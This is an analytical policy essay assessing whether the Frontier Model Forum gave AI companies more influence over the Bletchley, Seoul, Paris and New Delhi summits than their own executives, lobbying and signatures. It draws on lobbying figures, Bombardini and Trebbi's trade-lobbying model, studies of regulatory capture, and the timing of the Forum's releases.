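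The founders do not seem to be abandoning the Frontier Model Forum, which was still publishing new guidance on cyber risks in late 2026 with the support of all three companies. The Forum could continue to run the confidential exchange while SAFA sets standards and approves auditors. Keeping these roles separate would help, because a company is more likely to admit a flaw to a body that cannot punish it.

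## Did the Forum carry more weight than its members acting alone?

At the summits, the member companies mostly achieved more through their own executives, policies and signatures than through the Forum. The Forum did better in the technical work that followed, where rivals needed something they would all use. The table below sorts the documented effects by summit and by the four tests of influence. "No evidence" means that no public record connects the Forum or its members acting alone to a result, which does not rule out private influence.

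| Summit | Access | Agenda | Text | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Individual, plus one place for the Forum | Individual, in part | Collective, weakly | Individual |
| Seoul, 2024 | Individual, plus a place for the Forum | Individual | Host-brokered | Individual and collective |
| Paris, 2025 | Individual, plus a side event for the Forum | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
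| New Delhi, 2026 | Individual, plus panel seats for the Forum | No evidence | Host-brokered | No evidence yet |

The Bletchley text is the only summit text with documented signs of the companies' joint influence. The British definition of frontier AI closely follows wording that the four founders published together in July 2023, before the Forum had hired anyone. The companies could have agreed on that wording without paying dues to a non-profit for three years, so the definition is evidence for the value of joint wording but provides little evidence for the value of the Forum as an organisation.

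The Seoul text matters more, because it contains the most demanding promises companies made at any summit. Its central idea, thresholds, came from METR, from the British government's paper on good practice, and from the frameworks that individual companies had already published. If the Forum had closed in April 2024, the commitments would probably have read the same.

The Forum's added weight is hardest to judge in the follow-through to the Seoul summit. Each company wrote its own framework, and Meta published its version before the Forum guidance that it resembles. The Forum did add weight with its biosafety threshold, since no member could have declared an industry consensus by itself. The same applies to the Virology Capabilities Test, which the Fund paid for and companies shared through the Forum. Neither the threshold nor the test appears in a summit declaration, but both relate to what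 companies check before they release a model, which is arguably more important than how a declaration describes the risk.

### The case for a shared body

Someone who thinks the Forum gives its members extra weight could argue as follows:

1. Governments would rather have one technical contact than deal with each developer separately.
2. Wording that several rivals have agreed on carries more weight than one company's proposal.
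3. Officials and the public are less suspicious of a joint non-profit than of a single company defending its own product.

If all three premises hold, a company should often get more from an hour of work on a Forum paper than from an hour with a minister.

The first premise is true of some technical agencies, such as NIST, which included the Forum in its group on AI measurement. But Britain, South Korea, India and the White House went directly to the companies when they wanted promises. An official who spoke to the Forum would also have to contact xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers separately.

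A technical contact is also most useful if it supplies evidence that officials lack. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law.

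This finding weakens the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least in public comments, and also the companies' claim to be an indispensable source of evidence. However, the study counted trade associations separately from businesses, so the finding does not directly describe the Forum. A company's most valuable knowledge may also come from unpublished tests, which it cannot cite.

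Tran and colleagues also describe an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. So even if NIST cited one of the Forum's comments, that alone would be poor evidence that the Forum had changed anything.

The second premise is the strongest of the three. One expert quoted in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, said that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", because governments often defer to industry. California's frontier AI law now gives industry consensus a legal use too.

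But a consensus among six rival companies tends to come late and leave out the hardest questions, as the Forum's guidance on safety frameworks did. A company that wants something specific quickly has good reason to ask for it on its own.

The third premise is doubtful where governments are concerned. People suspect cooperating rivals of collusion, which may be worse than the self-interest they suspect in a single company. In autumn 2026, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust law that would let them coordinate a slowdown in AI development. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration treated the request as an attempt to protect the companies' market position. The head of Cohere had similarly called the founders of the planned standards body a cartel.

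Among the companies themselves, the premise holds up better, as their wide use of the virology test suggests.

### Executives, signatures and money

The case against the Forum begins with who was in the room. Chief executives had their own invitations to Bletchley, and they did at least as well in New Delhi. Nadesalingam, in *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, complains that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, held a separate roundtable with chief executives and offered universities nothing similar. By his count, about 150 academics attended, against many hundreds of people from industry. His article is an opinion piece by an academic who wants more seats for academics, but the roundtable is the kind of access that the Forum has never had. (It is less clear that a roundtable with a prime minister is a good place to settle how to test a model for biological risks.)

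The fact that companies signed the Seoul commitments individually is weaker evidence against the Forum's influence than it seems. The Forum cannot bind its members, so each would have had to sign for itself even if the Forum had drafted every clause. The stronger evidence is that ten companies outside the Forum made the same commitments on the same day as its six members, so a company evidently did not need the Forum to negotiate for it or persuade it to sign.

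The third argument concerns money. The table gives the members' spending on lobbying the US federal government in the first half of 2026.

| Member of the Forum | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $13.1 million |
| Amazon | $8.8 million |
| Google | about $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | about $5 million |
| Anthropic | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | $2.2 million |

Together, the six companies spent about $39 million on lobbying in six months, 13 times the $3 million that the Frontier Model Forum took in during all of fiscal 2025. The totals for Meta and Amazon combine first-quarter figures from Axios with second-quarter figures from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. The other four totals come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article.

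The two AI start-ups are catching up with the older companies in lobbying spending, which nearly tripled at Anthropic and nearly doubled at OpenAI. Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025, and its second-quarter lobbying included AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Standards are part of the Forum's stated mission, but Anthropic still pays its own lobbyists to work on them.

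Lobbying spending remained high afterwards. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) described a spike in spending by AI companies that quarter, as they faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

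The difference in staff is just as large. Issue One (2026), an American group that campaigns on money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for Nvidia and five Forum members in the second quarter. The Forum can afford only a small team for all its work.

These totals exaggerate the contrast in some ways, because large technology companies also lobby on taxes, trade and export controls, which have little to do with the Forum's work. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* counted only AI-related work and found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for it in 2025. Microsoft, Meta and Google were the biggest spenders. That total covers every client, but it is still more than 40 times the Forum's revenue.

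These figures exclude election spending. AI developers, their executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups linked to the industry before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The donors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Sam Altman and investors with no connection to the Forum.

American filings also do not show what the companies spent on persuading officials in London, Seoul, Paris or New Delhi. They are good evidence of how the companies try to influence laws in Washington, but only indirect evidence about the summits.

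Money does not measure influence directly either. Lobbying budgets pay mainly for access to officials, while the Forum's budget pays for papers and meetings. Lobbyists probably could not have persuaded rival developers to use the same virology test, however much the companies spent. Still, when the companies want something from a legislature, they spend most of their money outside the Forum.

### Company staff in both channels

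The companies' own policy staff hold most of the seats on the Forum's board, so it may be a mistake to treat the Forum and its members as separate actors, as the comparison so far has done.

The antitrust requests show how hard it can be to separate the Forum's influence from that of its members acting alone. Anthropic first asked the US government for guidance, the Forum's director did so later, and AI companies then sought the exemption. The idea could have passed from Anthropic to the Forum and on to the other companies, but it is just as likely that each of them ran into the same legal problem independently. If officials had agreed to the request, outsiders could not have told whether the Forum or individual members had persuaded them.

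Disagreements among the members, such as the one over a standards body, make it easier to distinguish the Forum's influence from that of members acting alone. A company that wants a particular law has to write clauses that its rivals may dislike.

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, organisations that evaluate models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic then called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, The Next Web reported that month.

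The Forum has published nothing comparable. It has commented on agencies' questions and draft guidance, but its six member companies would struggle to agree on who should license evaluators or which state laws Congress should override.

The objection about the board is therefore right that when all six companies want the same thing, the public record cannot show whether the Forum or its members obtained it. Still, if the Forum closed, the companies would lose their confidential exchange of jailbreaks, a place to agree on common thresholds and the manager of the Fund's remaining grants. They would keep their summit invitations, lobbyists and ability to sign a pledge.

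This answer could underestimate the Forum's influence. Policy staff who meet regularly through the Forum may learn one another's positions and then take similar requests to governments separately. The Forum would have shaped those requests, but the result would look exactly like six companies acting alone. Minutes or correspondence might reveal this influence, but the Forum publishes neither.

### When firms lobby together

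Economists have studied the choice between joint and separate lobbying in trade policy, where companies ask for tariffs on competing imports. Bombardini and Trebbi (2011), in *Competition and Political Organization*, used American federal lobbying reports from 1999 to 2001. They matched 3,448 companies and associations to their industries, then calculated the shares of each industry's trade lobbying spending that came from individual firms and from trade associations.

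In most industries, either individual firms or associations did more than 90 per cent of the lobbying. Firms did so in roughly 40 to 55 per cent of industries, depending on the sample, and associations in another 15 to 20 per cent.

To explain the difference, the two economists estimated an equation of this form:

Individual share = β₀ + β₁ × substitutability + β₂ × concentration + other factors

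Bombardini and Trebbi found that firms lobbied alone more often when customers were less ready to switch between their industry's products as prices changed (low substitutability), and when the four largest firms produced more of the industry's output. In industries with low substitutability, the underlying tendency to lobby alone was 18 to 28 percentage points higher than in other industries, and the observed share of lobbying done alone was about 4 to 6 points higher.

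Their theoretical model explains why. In it, two domestic companies each face a foreign rival that makes an identical product. Either company can lobby for a tariff on its own product, or the two can lobby together for tariffs on both. A tariff on one product lets its domestic maker charge more.

If the two domestic products are very different, customers will mostly pay the higher price, and lobbying alone works well. If the products are similar, customers will switch to the other domestic company. Each company would then prefer both tariffs to rise at once, so that its customers have no cheaper alternative. But under joint lobbying, each member pays for a benefit that its rival shares, so each contributes too little. In the model, the companies form an association only when their products are similar enough for the advantage to outweigh this problem.

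This result goes against the usual expectation that fierce competitors find it hard to cooperate. Its predictions for frontier AI are mixed. The industry is highly concentrated, which points towards separate lobbying and is consistent with the spending figures. But many customers can switch between companies' models fairly easily, which points towards joint lobbying.

The type of benefit probably matters too. A shared method for testing models affects every developer, much as a tariff on a whole industry affects every company in it. A rule that exempts models with freely available files helps only the companies that release such models, so it resembles a tariff on one product. By analogy, we would expect companies to use a shared body for common methods and their own lobbyists for special treatment, which is roughly how the Forum's members behave. Bombardini and Trebbi also cite survey evidence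 that firms lobby together mostly for general laws.

An earlier version of the paper also offers the Forum's supporters some encouragement. In it, the economists found that industries that lobbied through an association received more protection from imports than those whose firms mostly lobbied alone. They did not establish why, and industries that organise easily may have other advantages, in which case the association itself contributed little.

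The analogy is limited because the data are about 25 years old and cover tariffs, which governments can grant product by product. Unlike tariffs, whose costs fall mainly on others, safety rules can also cost the companies that ask for them. The Forum says that it does not lobby, so the model may explain the companies' lobbying budgets better than their decision to create the Forum.

### Two studies of regulatory capture

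Research on the AI industry itself is more recent and less precise. In 17 interviews in January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues asked experts how companies influence American AI policy. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics, think tank researchers and others, including a few people in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interviewee read a list of ways to influence policy, could add to it, and said which were most relevant to AI.

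| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| The status of company experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Interviewees most often named agenda-setting, which companies can do alone or through a body like the Forum. One gave the example of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which a single company wrote and regulators could adopt as a starting point. That matches what happened before the Seoul summit. Interviewees mentioned trade associations mainly as lobbyists against regulation, and two thought the largest members might control what such associations say. That should be harder in the Forum, where each voting member appoints one director.

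Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more that companies would get weak rules, or none, than that companies would use strict rules to keep out competitors. Only three discussed effects on competition. The common suspicion that large developers want regulation as a barrier to smaller developers therefore had little support in this group, at least in early 2024, before the industry proposed its own standards body.

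The study recorded what informed people believed but did not measure how much any method changed a policy. The researchers did not choose their interviewees at random and looked only for harmful influence in the United States. They also finished before the Forum published any guidance on safety frameworks. The remark about industry consensus, the best support for the Forum's importance, came from one person.

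*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "playing victim" and hyping technology. Two researchers read each of 100 news articles and marked which mechanisms it described. Seventy-five of the articles came from Reuters and dated from the months around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. The other 25 came from a collection that experts had compiled while studying the subject.

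One analysis counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The largest groups involved shaping public debate and breaking or evading existing laws. The Reuters articles contained about two mechanisms each around the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and about three each around the Paris summit.

The mechanism closest to the Forum is "standard setting in consortia", in which a group of companies develops and dictates practices without other interested parties. The description fits only in part, because the Forum invites outside experts to comment, though its members make the decisions. The mechanism was not among the ten most common, which together made up half of all instances. Taken at face value, this suggests that joint standard-setting is a minor part of the industry's influence.

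However, news coverage is a poor way to detect the Forum's influence. Journalists write about lawsuits and chief executives, and few attend working groups on subjects such as biosafety thresholds. The results also depended heavily on which articles were used. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. Companies are unlikely to have lobbied so little around the summits, so the Reuters figure probably reflects what the agency covered.

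The labels involved a lot of judgement as well. The two readers initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, agreed in part on 44 and disagreed completely on 35. They settled the differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say their results cannot show whether any mechanism affected regulation, but they also call capture an emergency that policymakers should act on. The counts alone don't support that conclusion, since a company can hype its product or complain about red tape without influencing regulation.

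### What the Forum released before each summit

The Forum's publication dates are limited evidence about whether it planned its work around the summits. The table lists what it released shortly before each one.

| Summit and opening date | Release by the Forum | Days before |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 1 November 2023 | Paper on red teaming, 24 October | 8 |
| Bletchley, 1 November 2023 | First director and the Fund, 25 October | 7 |
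| Seoul, 21 May 2024 | Amazon and Meta join, 20 May | 1 |
| Paris, 10 February 2025 | Brief on thresholds, 7 February | 3 |
| New Delhi, 16 February 2026 | Report on managing advanced cyber risks, 13 February | 3 |

The Forum did not publish so often that a release in the week before each summit would be expected anyway. Its full list has 43 items between July 2023 and July 2026, including news and comments to agencies, on 40 different dates. On a random day in those three years, the chance that the Forum had released something in the previous seven days is about 22 per cent. If the releases had nothing to do with the summits, the chance of finding one in the week before all four would be about 0.22⁴, or roughly 1 in 400.

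That figure overstates the evidence because it was calculated after the pattern had been noticed. New Delhi is also a weak case because the Forum released five items between 27 January and 23 February 2026, so almost any summit that month would have closely followed a release. Without New Delhi, the chance that the other three summits would all follow releases so closely by coincidence is about 1 in 90. Coincidence is still possible, but the Forum or its members probably timed at least some of the releases to the summits.

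Amazon and Meta may have joined the Forum the day before signing the Seoul commitments because it made for a good announcement. The brief on thresholds may have been written for the companies' deadline to publish their frameworks rather than for the French hosts.

The dates are evidence that the summits influenced the Forum's calendar, but not that the Forum influenced the summits. Journalists can quote a paper published three days before a summit, and panellists can discuss it, but it comes too late to change much in a declaration that diplomats have been negotiating for weeks. To change the text, the Forum would need to publish months earlier, while officials were still choosing their terms. The founders' press release of July 2023, published 98 days before Bletchley, is the only item on the list whose wording clearly reappeared in a summit text.
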